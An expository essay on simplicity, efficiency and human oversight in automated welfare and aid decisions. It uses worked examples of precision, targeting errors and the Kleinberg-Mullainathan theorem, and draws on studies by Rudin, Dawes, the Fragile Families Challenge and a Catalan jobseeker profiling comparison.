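# Simplicity, efficiency and human oversight in AI systems for welfare and humanitarian aid

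## What simplicity, efficiency and human oversight mean in benefits and aid

Governments and aid agencies use automated systems to help decide who receives a pension, a disability benefit, home care or emergency cash, how much each person gets, and whose claims officials investigate. A rule-based system applies only rules or formulas that people wrote, while a learned model applies a scoring rule that machine learning has fitted to past cases. Both kinds of system can handle more claims than an office full of staff, but they can also wrongly cut off a person's only income. Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed benefit recipients by demanding repayments based on automated income averaging, which is simple arithmetic.

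Critics of AI systems in welfare and aid usually ask for a simpler system or for a human in charge, and lawmakers in several places now require human oversight. Both requests are vague until someone specifies what should be simple and what the human can do. A formula with four inputs can be part of a procedure that no applicant understands. The human in charge may be a clerk with five minutes for each file, or a court that can halt the whole scheme.

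### The course of a claim

The World Bank's *Digital Delivery Systems for Social Protection* (2025) divides benefits administration into four phases: assess, enroll, provide and manage. *Adaptive Social Protection* (Smith and Bowen, 2024), a World Bank paper on cash transfers after disasters, divides the same process into nine steps, from outreach and registration to payment, grievances and exit.

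When someone claims a sickness benefit, software may process their form, medical report and bank statements before an official opens the file. Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, uses a platform that reads attachments and sorts them by type. According to the OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security*, the platform processed over 16 million attachments in 2024 and saved an estimated 38 person-years of staff work. It does not decide eligibility, but a misfiled bank statement could still delay a payment.

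Someone then has to decide whether the applicant qualifies, for how long and for how much. Software can calculate the amount, or recommend the whole decision to a case handler. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a guide to the European Union's AI Act, treats such a recommendation as high-risk even though an official makes the decision. Case handlers can also use language models, which generate text after training on very large amounts of it. The guide treats a chatbot as high-risk if it answers the handler's legal questions about a particular claim, because the answers shape the decision. It exempts a tool that summarises medical reports, so long as the handler reviews the relevant information in the reports themselves. Handlers can easily fail to meet this condition in practice, since a summary saves time mainly when they read less of the original.

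When money or staff run short, even eligible people may not get help. Software may rank them for a limited number of home-care hours or social housing units, and those low on the list wait or go without. Software may also flag a claim as suspicious and pass it to an investigator. The Commission points out that the flag alone can expose a claimant to delay, suspension or refusal. Once payments begin, the agency can check a recipient's records against other databases again, and a mismatch may lead it to reduce the benefit, stop it or demand money back.

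If she disputes the result, another official may review it, and she may then appeal to a tribunal or court. Software can sort this work too. After the pandemic, Canada had a backlog of employment insurance claims awaiting review. *AI and the Future of Social Protection in OECD Countries* (OECD, 2025) describes a machine learning model that predicted the outcome of each recalculation, so officers had fewer old claims to examine.

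A misread attachment and a stopped payment do very different damage, and the damage depends on who suffers it. Smith and Bowen describe how poor households without savings, credit or insurance respond to a disaster. They take children out of school to earn money, borrow at high interest, sell the assets they work with, or leave. A stopped benefit is a smaller shock than a flood, but a household without savings has much the same ways of coping with it. Paying the arrears three months later does not bring back a tool or animal the family has sold.

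Claimants can also be vulnerable because they lack the means to object. Someone who is ill or recently displaced may have little time, may not read the language of the decision letter, and may not know a lawyer or adviser who could explain the deadline. An agency that measures its errors by counting successful appeals will therefore undercount them, especially among the people they hurt most.

### Simplicity of the model, the process and the law

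A model is simple if it has few inputs and a person can read the calculation. A process is simple if it has few steps and few actors, and a law is simple if it has few conditions and exceptions. A benefit programme can be simple in any one of these ways without the others.

Simple software can be part of a complicated process, as it is in Catalonia. A 2015 regional law obliges energy companies to maintain a minimum supply to customers who cannot pay and who meet certain criteria of need. The OECD study found that, before automation, the procedure required five data exchanges, three consents and a manual assessment. A public consortium then built a rule-based system that checks the criteria, fills in the report and always gives the same result for the same inputs. But energy companies still send their lists in spreadsheets of varying formats, civil servants upload them, and the software draws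 on databases at several levels of government. Other members of the household must explicitly agree before the municipality can see their tax data. The OECD concludes that the data flows and legal requirements can make the outcome hard to understand, even when the software's rules are simple.

The law was also a difficulty because municipalities, lacking clear regulation and guidance, had applied it in different ways. By one estimate, more than half of eligible households missed out before automation. The OECD credits the system with reducing that share by sparing households some of the steps, but it gives no comparable estimate for the period after automation.

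Pakistan, by contrast, used complex technology but kept the process simple for claimants. After the 2010 floods, the government opened 101 local centres where people could enroll, complain and often collect their money in one place, as Smith and Bowen recount. Staff confirmed identities by biometric screening.

### From a fixed formula to a language model

A fixed formula, such as a standard rate minus half of the claimant's earnings, is among the simplest systems, and anyone can check it by hand. A points score is slightly more complex. An assessor adds points for each daily task that a person cannot do alone, and the person qualifies if the total reaches a threshold. The score is a rule-based system if people chose the points, and a learned model if software fitted them to past cases. Even the learned version is interpretable, meaning that a person can read and follow the whole calculation.

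The proxy means test is a statistical model that can still be simple. It is a formula that estimates a household's poverty from observable traits such as housing, assets and family size. *Targeting the Poorest*, published by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, explains that the designers use regression on survey data to find how strongly each trait is associated with poverty. The weights therefore come from data, but the finished formula is fixed and may fit on one page.

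Readable inputs matter as much as a short calculation. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a system that predicts misconduct by police officers. A supervisor can understand "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" as a reason for a high score, but cannot use "positive first principal component of arrest data", a statistical combination of many variables, even if it is the only input.

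A large learned model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can fully follow. Its users have to rely on a second piece of software to explain a score afterwards, and that explanation only approximates the model's calculation. Language models are even more complex. They have vastly more parameters than a benefit formula has terms, and depending on their settings, they can give different answers to the same question. Governments had been slow to adopt them as of 2025. *The OECD's “Governing with Artificial Intelligence” report analyzes 200 real-world use cases*, a summary by the Catalan consortium AOC, lists rule-based and machine learning systems as the most common and generative AI as still rare.

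A black box is a system that hides how it reaches its results from the people who use it or are affected by it. Either complexity or secrecy can make a system a black box. A claimant who isn't allowed to see a four-line formula is no better able to understand how their case was decided than one assessed by a neural network.

### Efficiency and whose costs it counts

An agency may call a system efficient because it is fast, because each case costs less, or because the money reaches the people it is meant for. These aims often conflict. Smith and Bowen advise that after a disaster, speed should, within reason, come before accuracy. They recommend that the programme tolerate some payments to people who do not need them and quickly add people in need who were left out. They also note that when the budget is tight, even the tolerated payments take money from someone in greater need.

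Small savings per case can add up. If a Finnish person-year is about 1,600 working hours, the 38 person-years saved at Kela come to roughly 14 seconds per attachment. A per-case figure like this counts only the agency's time, not the afternoon a claimant spends in a queue or the month of letters it takes her to overturn a mistake. An agency can therefore lower its own figure by moving work onto her.

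### Oversight of a case and oversight of a system

Case-level oversight is a person's power to examine and change the result in an individual case. The simplest form is an override, in which an authorised person replaces the system's result with another. System-level oversight consists of testing, audit, court review and the power to suspend the whole system.

People can oversee individual cases without being able to see how a model works. Germany's Federal Employment Agency uses a machine-learning model to sort job advertisements into standard categories. Staff see the original advertisement beside the proposed entries, each with a confidence score, and can accept, change or reject them. The agency estimates that the work now takes over 60 per cent less time. The OECD notes that the model is opaque, but staff can still check its output against the advertisement. Few benefit decisions are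 so easy to check. Staff cannot compare a predicted risk of fraud with a source document, because the truth emerges only after an investigation, if at all.

Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the official who decides individual cases from the people who choose the system and set its goals. In their example, job centre software recommends training for some unemployed people and an official makes the final decision. An official who can override any recommendation can follow her own policy, and the people who chose the software then no longer control the result. She may draw on facts that the software lacks, or on her prejudices. Because she also makes decisions, someone has to oversee her too.

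Auditors and caseworkers also see different errors. A caseworker may notice that the system has misread a claimant's payslip, but she is unlikely to notice from twenty files that it picks out single mothers twice as often as other people. An auditor with all the files can calculate that rate. Outside auditors need access, but none of the three agencies in the OECD study kept a public register of its AI systems or published the code.

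Case-level oversight is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Better explanations do not necessarily prevent it. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Lack of time probably makes the bias worse, and budget cuts can reduce the time available for review.

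### Ten thousand claims

An agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 contain errors. Some errors may be fraud and others honest mistakes. A system flags 1,000 claims for review, and 200 of these contain errors.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Correct | 800 | 8,700 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that contain an error, here 200 / 1,000 = 20%. Recall is the share of all erroneous claims that the system flags, here 200 / 500 = 40%. The system misses the other 300 errors, and 800 people whose claims were correct come under review.

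A random draw of 1,000 claims would contain about 50 errors, so the system finds four times as many from the same number of reviews. Amarasinghe and colleagues give a similar case, in which 5 per cent of homes have lead hazards and a model is right about 30 per cent of the homes it selects. The model far outperforms random inspection, even though most of its selections are wrong. They argue that agencies should judge a model by its precision within their screening capacity, the number of cases that staff can examine. Overall accuracy would be misleading here, because the system classifies 8,900 of the 10,000 claims correctly, or 89 per cent, while a system that flagged nobody would score 95 per cent.

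Precision also depends on how common errors are. If an agency used the same system for a benefit where only 100 claims in 10,000 contain errors, and it still caught 40 per cent of them and flagged 8.4 per cent of correct claims, it would flag about 874 claims. Only 40 of those would contain errors, so precision would fall below 5 per cent.

Staff must now check the 1,000 flagged claims, which takes 500 hours at 30 minutes each. Cutting each review to 5 minutes saves the agency 417 hours without changing the model, and a chart of the procedure would still show a human reviewing every flag. Suppose, for illustration, that the hurried reviewers wrongly confirm one in ten of the 800 false alarms. Eighty people then lose money they are entitled to, and the figures for staff time do not include this loss.

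The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether payments continue during the review. OECD's 2025 paper says that people will probably tolerate more false alarms from a tool that sorts calls by urgency than from one that triggers severe action. If the 800 claimants are paid while they wait, the false alarms cause them some worry and paperwork. If the agency suspends payment as soon as a claim is flagged, all 800 go without payment before anyone has looked at their files.

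### Errors in choosing whom to help

Aid programmes measure their mistakes as exclusion error, the share of eligible people whom a programme leaves out, and inclusion error, the share of recipients who are not in the group it is meant for. If "flagged" is replaced with "chosen for aid" in the table above, exclusion error equals one minus recall, and inclusion error equals one minus precision. Unlike in a fraud check, where the person wrongly selected suffers, in an aid programme the harm falls on the person wrongly passed over.

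The UN World Food Programme's *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025) distinguishes design errors, where the criteria miss people in need, from implementation errors, where staff apply sound criteria badly. In its design example, 70 of 100 households are vulnerable, and the criteria select 50 households, of which 40 are vulnerable. Inclusion error is 10 / 50, or 20 per cent, and exclusion error is 30 / 70, or 43 per cent. With only 50 places, even perfect criteria would have left out 20 of the 70 vulnerable households, or 29 per cent. Most of the exclusion error in this example therefore comes from the size of the programme, and a better model could not remove that part.

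WFP tells its offices never to accept an error rate of 50 per cent or more, reasoning that targeting would then be no better than random selection, but this is true only in special cases. A lottery for the 50 places would produce an inclusion error of about 30 per cent, because 30 of the 100 households are not vulnerable. If a programme were meant for the poorest fifth of a population, the lottery's inclusion error would be about 80 per cent. DFAT's study of proxy means tests in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka found exclusion and inclusion errors between 44 and 55 per cent when programmes covered a fifth of the population. The formulas therefore did much better than a lottery but still missed about half of the people they were meant to find.

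## Theoretical arguments for and against simple models

The proxy means tests that DFAT studied missed about half of the poorest households, and a more complex model might find more of them. Some computer scientists and psychologists argue that a model people can read is usually about as accurate as one they can't. Others have proved that, under certain assumptions, any simple rule could be made both more accurate and fairer. The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "simple".

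### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects to the common practice of using a second model to explain a black box. She points out that the second model cannot match the black box in every case, because the black box would then be unnecessary. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a claimant cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

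A second model built to explain the first may give the wrong reasons even when its results are the same. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the American data she used. An explanation based on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions, and a defendant would then read that he is high-risk because he is black, even though the model does not use race.

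Complex models also give staff more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). For forms with five entries, the figure is about 5 per cent.

A readable model is easier to combine with facts that are not in the database. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Similarly, a caseworker whose claimant has just left hospital can sensibly adjust a score only if she can see whether it already includes the claimant's health.

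These arguments would not be enough if interpretable models were much less accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, rent and number of children. Most benefit records are tables of this kind, but scanned letters and medical reports are not. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the errors they found in the data.

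In one of Rudin's methods for fitting an interpretable model to past cases, a computer searches for the set of rules with the lowest value of

(share of past cases classified wrongly) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search can be very hard, and Rudin concedes that many organisations lack analysts who can do it. She replies that their time costs less than a flawed model does.

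Rudin reports that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. Her experience is in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, so applying the claim to welfare is an extrapolation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial that takes the same position, adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, the popularity of black boxes is poor evidence that agencies need them. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. She also proposes a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems to suit a benefits agency better, because the agency could follow it without first deciding who is right about the theory.

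### Many models that fit the same data

Rudin also gives a mathematical reason to expect that accurate, readable models often exist. It rests on the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, a philosophical paper on trade-offs in AI, writes the condition for a model h as

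L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

where L is the error on past data, h* is the best model and ε is the loss of accuracy that someone is willing to tolerate. If the best model is wrong about 20 per cent of past cases and ε is one percentage point, every model with an error of up to 21 per cent is in the set.

Rudin reasons that when the number of past cases is limited, many models often fit them about equally well. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes some that a person can read. The argument assumes that the set is large and varied, which Rudin infers from the fact that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. She suspects that such sets are common, so her argument justifies looking for a readable model but does not guarantee that one exists. If the best readable model in the example were wrong in about 24 per cent of cases, the agency would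 have to choose between accuracy and readability.

Models with the same accuracy can treat the same person differently. Two models that are each wrong in 20 per cent of yes-or-no cases can disagree in up to 40 per cent of them, if they make their mistakes on different people. An agency that picks one of the models at random also decides at random which of the people they disagree on will get help. Rudin sees the variety of equally accurate models as an opportunity, because experts can choose one that makes sense to them. Fazelpour adds that these models can differ in how they treat different groups, so the agency can look for one that is also fairer.

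### Dawes and crude weights

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. In a proper linear model, the weights are the ones that best predict the outcome, as in regression. In an improper model, the weights are chosen by a cruder method, the crudest being to weight every input equally. Earlier psychological research had shown that proper models beat expert intuition at predicting numerical outcomes such as graduate students' grades. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presented evidence that improper models do too.

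In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) retells Dawes's example of a score for marriages that compares how often a couple has sex with how often they argue. In a colleague's data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The score was therefore right about 40 of 42 couples, although this is a tiny sample.

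Equal weights work only if each input has some value as a predictor and the inputs are on comparable scales, according to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Cook (2013) quotes in *Robustness of equal weights*. Suppose the average household in a district has two dependants, with a standard deviation of one, and an income of 200, with a standard deviation of 50. If each standard deviation towards greater need counts as one point, a household with four dependants and an income of 150 scores three points, two for its size and one for its low income. Regression might find better weights, but in a small survey it would partly fit them to chance.

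Dawes compared crude scores with human intuition and regression, so his result does not show that crude scores match modern machine learning. Equal weights will also do badly if one input matters far more than the others, or if an input matters only in combination with another. A small aid agency with a few hundred survey responses has more reason to rely on Dawes's result than a national tax office with millions of records.

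### Why simple rules can be unfair

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan argue against simple models. In their model, an institution has a limited number of places and wants to fill them with the applicants who have the highest true value, such as the chance of finishing a course. That value depends only on an applicant's features, not on whether they belong to the advantaged group, A, or the disadvantaged group, D. Group D is disadvantaged in that the ratio of A-applicants to D-applicants rises with each increase in true value.

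*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) defines a simple prediction function as one that sorts applicants into cells by checking some features and ignoring the rest. The function assigns everyone in a cell the cell's average value, and at least one cell contains people whose true values differ. Rules that drop a variable and short decision trees both fit this definition. The paper measures efficiency as the average true value of the people admitted, and equity as the share of them who come from group D.

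Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any simple function, there is a more complex one that is at least as efficient and as equitable for any number of places, and both more efficient and more equitable for some numbers. They also prove that adding group membership to a simple function that ignores it makes the function more efficient and less equitable.

Suppose a job centre knows whether each applicant for a training course has a school certificate and whether she passed a short test. It has 100 applicants from a well-off district (group A) and 100 from a poor one (group D).

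| Certificate | Passed test | Chance of finishing | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 40 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 20 | 30 |
| No | Yes | 0.6 | 30 | 20 |
| No | No | 0.2 | 10 | 40 |

If the centre ignores the test, it gives everyone with a certificate a score of 0.7 and everyone else 0.4, so it ranks people who have only a certificate (true value 0.5) above people who have only passed the test (true value 0.6). It also cannot tell its strongest applicants from the other certificate holders, so it has to fill its ten places by drawing lots among all 100 of them. On average, seven of the ten it admits will finish and four will come from group D. The ten strongest applicants from the poor district each have a one in ten chance of a place.

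A better rule first admits those ten applicants and then draws lots among the other certificate holders. With ten places, all go to group D, and nine of the ten people admitted finish. With 50 places, the average chance of finishing rises from 0.70 to 0.72, and group D's share of places rises from 40 to 47 per cent. With 100 places or more, the two rules admit the same people in the same proportions. The new rule is never worse than the old one, as the theorem implies.

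But the new rule puts applicants from the poor district ahead of applicants from the well-off one who have the same certificate and test result. If the centre uses the test but may not consider the district, the 50 places go to the 50 people with both qualifications, of whom only ten are from group D. The average chance of finishing rises to 0.9, but group D's share falls from 40 to 20 per cent. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge, with their own example, that the fully accurate ranking can be less equitable than a simple one. Their definition of disadvantage also implies that group D is scarcest at the top of the ranking, so no rule that ignores group membership gives it a smaller share than the accurate ranking does. The new rule in this example improves equity because the centre is allowed to favour group D, and the extra complexity alone would not have that effect.

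The same table shows why a simplified rule creates an incentive to discriminate. An applicant's district doesn't help the centre predict their chances if it knows both the certificate and the test result, but it does once the centre ignores the test, because certificate holders from group A are more likely to have passed it. Their average value is 0.77, against 0.60 for certificate holders from group D. A centre with 60 places that cares only about completion would give all of them to group A, whereas the certificate rule would give 24 to group D.

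Group membership can even be more useful than a real qualification. In an example adapted from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, a person qualifies by meeting at least two of three conditions. Members of group A have a 90 per cent chance of meeting each condition, members of group D have a 10 per cent chance, and half of the applicants are in each group. If an agency can ask only one question, about 97 per cent of the people it selects by group will qualify, compared with 91 per cent of those it selects by any one condition. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial disparities in job callbacks grew after local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records. One explanation is that employers used race as a substitute for the missing information.

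### From the theorem to a benefits office

The theorem guarantees an improvement but not its size. The proof sometimes moves only a small fraction of applicants from one cell to another, and an agency might reasonably give up such a gain for a rule that its staff can read. Rudin's argument and the theorem can therefore both be right, since a readable model may be within one percentage point of the best one and still leave room for improvement.

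The proof also assumes that the institution knows every true value exactly, but an agency has to estimate them. If the job centre had only 20 past trainees of each kind, it would put the two middle rows of the table in the wrong order about one time in five. With 20 yes-or-no features there are more than a million combinations, and most would contain few past cases or none. Kleinberg and Mullainathan recognise that statisticians simplify models for this reason, and they describe the loss of equity as a further disadvantage of doing so. But the more complex rule may not be better when an agency builds it from real data.

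Many of the scores that agencies use are also simple in a different sense. In the table, an applicant's chance of finishing is 0.2, plus 0.3 for a certificate and 0.4 for passing the test. A score that gives three points for the certificate and four for the test is short enough to fit on a postcard, and it ranks everyone correctly. It gives different scores to people with different chances of finishing, so the theorem does not apply to it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave linear scores as an open question, and most proxy means tests are linear scores. With Dawes's equal weights, however, the two middle rows would tie, and a more general version of the theorem covers such ties.

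The definition of disadvantage is also demanding, because a lower average for group D isn't enough to meet it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which group D has a lower average value (0.174 against 0.182) but more people at the very top. In that case, adding group membership to a simplified rule helps group D.

The model has no claimants who change their behaviour, no appeals and no officials who can override the result. It also assumes that information is accurate and takes no effort to collect, although each extra question takes a claimant's time and gives staff another entry to mistype. Gaming is a particular problem for readable rules, since people can learn what to hide. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward only real improvement, so that someone who raises her credit score also becomes more creditworthy. This answer fits proxy means tests poorly, because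 a family can hide a bicycle from an assessor, or put off mending its roof, and be scored as poorer although its income has not changed. Secrecy might reduce such behaviour, but it would also stop honest families from finding errors in their records.

### When disadvantage should raise a person's rank

Kleinberg and Mullainathan write about hiring, lending and college admission, where disadvantage lowers a person's rank. In need-based aid, disadvantage should raise a person's rank. Suppose the values in the table are the chances that a household is short of food, the two features are signs of hardship, and the columns for groups A and D count displaced and settled households respectively. The displaced households are worse off but take the place of the "advantaged" group, because they have more of what the programme selects for. Taken literally, the theorem's measure of equity would be the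 share of food parcels that goes to settled households.

One argument against simple rules is that a more complex rule can both target need more accurately and give a disadvantaged group a larger share of aid. Suppose an agency has 50 parcels, and displaced households are the disadvantaged group. If the agency checks only the first of two signs of hardship, 30 parcels go to displaced households on average, and 35 reach households that are short of food. If it checks both signs, these figures rise to 40 and 45. The agency doesn't need to know who is displaced, but the example assumes that it can estimate need accurately.

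The incentive to use group membership also reverses. An agency that checks one sign of hardship can improve its accuracy by putting displaced households first. With 60 parcels, it would give all of them to displaced households, including 20 whose chance of being short of food is 0.5, while ten settled households with a chance of 0.9 would get nothing. Poor families who live among better-off ones lose out from this shortcut, which is a familiar risk when an agency targets aid by location.

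Fraud checks are different because being selected for one is a burden. Suppose people with irregular earnings make more errors on their forms. If an agency's model leaves out the details that distinguish careful claimants from careless ones, the agency can find more errors by checking everyone with irregular earnings. It then investigates careful claimants in that group because of other people's mistakes.

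### Accuracy and fair procedure

Philosophers disagree about what an agency should do if it has searched for a model that is both accurate and readable and failed to find one. Babic and colleagues, whom Fazelpour quotes, argue that accuracy may come first in a medical diagnosis, but that an institution allocating scarce resources may accept a less accurate model for the sake of a fair procedure. Benefits and aid are scarce resources. According to Fazelpour, Alex London holds that accuracy and reliability matter more than explanation in healthcare, and that institutions can often achieve the aims of interpretability in other ways, such as by testing a model on varied datasets.

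Fazelpour argues that both positions too quickly infer a conflict between values from a property of a model. A model's measured accuracy depends on what it predicts, which may not be what the agency cares about. In his example, a health system that wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs used predicted spending as a substitute. Spending was an especially poor measure of need for Black patients. A model that was worse at predicting spending could have been better at finding sick people. Interpretability can also fail to serve its purpose. Fazelpour cites a study in which people lost trust in predictions after seeing that they came from a simple decision tree.

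He also argues that a model's accuracy differs from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. Staff who understand a slightly less accurate model may know when to override it, and so may make better final decisions. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens. Updates can cause a similar problem, because a new version may be more accurate overall but wrong in cases where staff had learned to trust the old one.

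These arguments show that a trade-off in a formal model should not decide policy by itself, but Fazelpour does not claim that every conflict disappears. Sometimes there is no conflict. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be an interpretable model if its owner published it. Publishing such a model would not make it less accurate, so an agency cannot use the trade-off to justify keeping it secret.

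When a simple model is still less accurate than a black box, whether fair procedure can justify the loss depends largely on what people can do with the explanation. Suppose that a black box would miss 40 of every 100 eligible families and a readable formula would miss 43. If five of the 43 get their aid restored because they can read the formula, find a wrong entry and have it corrected in time, the formula leaves out 38 families, fewer than the black box. An agency may also owe people reasons even when the reasons change no decisions, but three more families then go without aid so that everyone can have an explanation, which is hard to defend in an emergency programme that pays out within days and hears no appeals.

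## How much accuracy simple models give up in tests on past records

The figures of 40 and 43 missed families are invented. To measure the real gap in accuracy between a simple model and a complex one, researchers use records of people whose outcomes they already know. They fit both models to some of the records, then compare the models' predictions for the rest with what happened. They test on separate records because a model with enough variables can reproduce every outcome it was fitted to and still predict new cases badly. The most realistic test for a benefits agency is to fit the models to earlier years and predict outcomes in later ones.

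### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 a group of social scientists invited other researchers to predict how American families would be doing when their child was 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the data and results. The families came from a long-running study of children born in large cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the parents from the birth onwards, and later the teachers and the children.

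Participants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected up to the age of nine. For half of the families they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. In all, 160 teams sent in valid predictions for other families. The organisers scored them by

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

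so that 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only 11 per cent smaller than guessing the average does, and an R² of 0.05 makes it less than 3 per cent smaller.

The organisers also fitted a benchmark, an ordinary regression with four variables that an expert chose. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best submissions, many of which used complex machine learning, were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many others were worse.

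Extra variables probably hurt some teams' predictions more than they helped. The teams had outcomes for about 2,100 families but six times as many variables, so an ordinary regression on all of them could have fitted every known outcome exactly by picking up coincidences. Machine learning methods have safeguards against this, but the safeguards don't always work.

Better methods might not have helped much either. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and combining them did not substantially improve accuracy. All the teams tended to mispredict outcomes for the same families, especially those who suffered an eviction or a layoff that most similar families avoided. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 families to find out why such events are hard to foresee. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, the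 researchers still describe predictions of this kind as surprisingly inaccurate, despite advances in AI.

A model with a low R² can still be useful for choosing whom to help. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring accuracy for yes-or-no outcomes, warns that the Challenge's scores are hard to compare across outcomes, because 21 per cent of carers in the training data had lost a job but only 6 per cent of families had faced eviction. Suppose a model puts a tenth of families in a high-risk group, where 22 per cent will be evicted, and the rest in a low-risk group, where about 4 per cent will be. Its R² is only 0.05, but an adviser who visited every family in the high-risk group would meet more than a third of the families facing eviction.

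Like Rudin, Salganik and colleagues recommend comparing a complex model with simple ones on the same task. They also say policymakers should ask whether any improvement justifies the resources needed to build and understand the complex model. The Challenge covers six outcomes in one American survey, and an agency's records may be more or less informative than the survey data.

### Rules and statistical models for jobseekers

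Many employment offices use such records to decide which newly unemployed people should get intensive help. This is called profiling, and it usually involves predicting long-term unemployment, which in most of Europe means a year or more without work. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021), a German study, reports that accuracy varies little between statistical methods, and that statistical models predict long-term unemployment much better than people do.

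Few offices test the rules that their officials write. The employment service of Catalonia scores jobseekers' employability from 0 to 139 points, and uses a decision tree to sort them into groups for different kinds of help. Officials set the weights by intuition. In *From rules to forests*, Junquera and Kern (2025) compared both tools with four models fitted to the service's records. Two were versions of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to estimate a probability. The other two, random forests and gradient boosting, are machine learning methods that combine many decision trees. They fitted the models to periods of unemployment that began between 2017 and 2020, and tested them on data from 2022.

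The comparison with the rules excluded everyone who had joined an employment programme, because a programme can make a sound prediction look like a false alarm. This happens if the rules flag someone as high-risk and a course then helps her find a job. But the exclusion may have removed some of the most vulnerable people. The remaining data covered 11,082 periods of unemployment, of which about 36 per cent lasted a year or more.

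The table shows how many jobseekers each method would select for help. The narrow lists suit an office with a fixed budget, while the wide lists suit one that wants to miss few people. The share selected is calculated from Junquera and Kern's other figures.

| Method | Share selected | Share of long-term unemployed found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based groups (narrow) | 18% | 20% | 40% |
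| Logistic regression (narrow) | 28% | 40% | 52% |
| Random forest (narrow) | 23% | 40% | 62% |
| Rule-based score (wide) | 80% | 85% | 38% |
| Logistic regression (wide) | 60% | 73% | 43% |
| Random forest (wide) | 68% | 86% | 45% |

The rule-based groups did little better than a lottery, which would have found 18 per cent of the long-term unemployed by selecting 18 per cent of jobseekers. The random forest found twice as many while selecting slightly more jobseekers.

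The methods also select different people. Only about a fifth of those on the random forest's narrow list were in the groups that the rules marked for intensive help, hardly more than chance would produce. Junquera and Kern attribute this to the rules' predictions being nearly random, not to the rules identifying risks that the models miss. Logistic regression and the random forest agree far more often, but each would still send help to many people whom the other would not select. The study does not break down the selections by nationality or income. Earlier research cited by Junquera and Kern found that a much simpler rule in Belgium was right in 58 per cent of cases and produced more false alarms for foreigners than for Belgians.

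The Catalan rules are a poor test of simple models, because they are fairly complicated and ignore past unemployment. The number of earlier spells of unemployment and the time since the last one were among the best predictors in all four statistical models, so a short rule that used them might have done much better. Dawes's crude scores beat human judgement, but the Catalan rules suggest that such an advantage depends on someone choosing the right inputs and checking the result. Staff seem to have doubted the rules too, since they changed the assigned group in 20 per cent of cases.

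Logistic regression is the fairer test of how much accuracy a simpler model loses, because it had the same data as the random forest. One measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who becomes long-term unemployed than to one who does not, so a coin toss scores 0.5. In the comparison with the rules, the rule-based score had an AUC of 0.59, logistic regression 0.65 and the random forest 0.74. But on all the 2022 records, logistic regression scored 0.74 and the best machine learning model 0.76. The simpler method was therefore less accurate by about 0.09 in one group of jobseekers and 0.02 in the other, in the same region and year. This regression also used 77 variables, so it was far from a formula that fits on a page.

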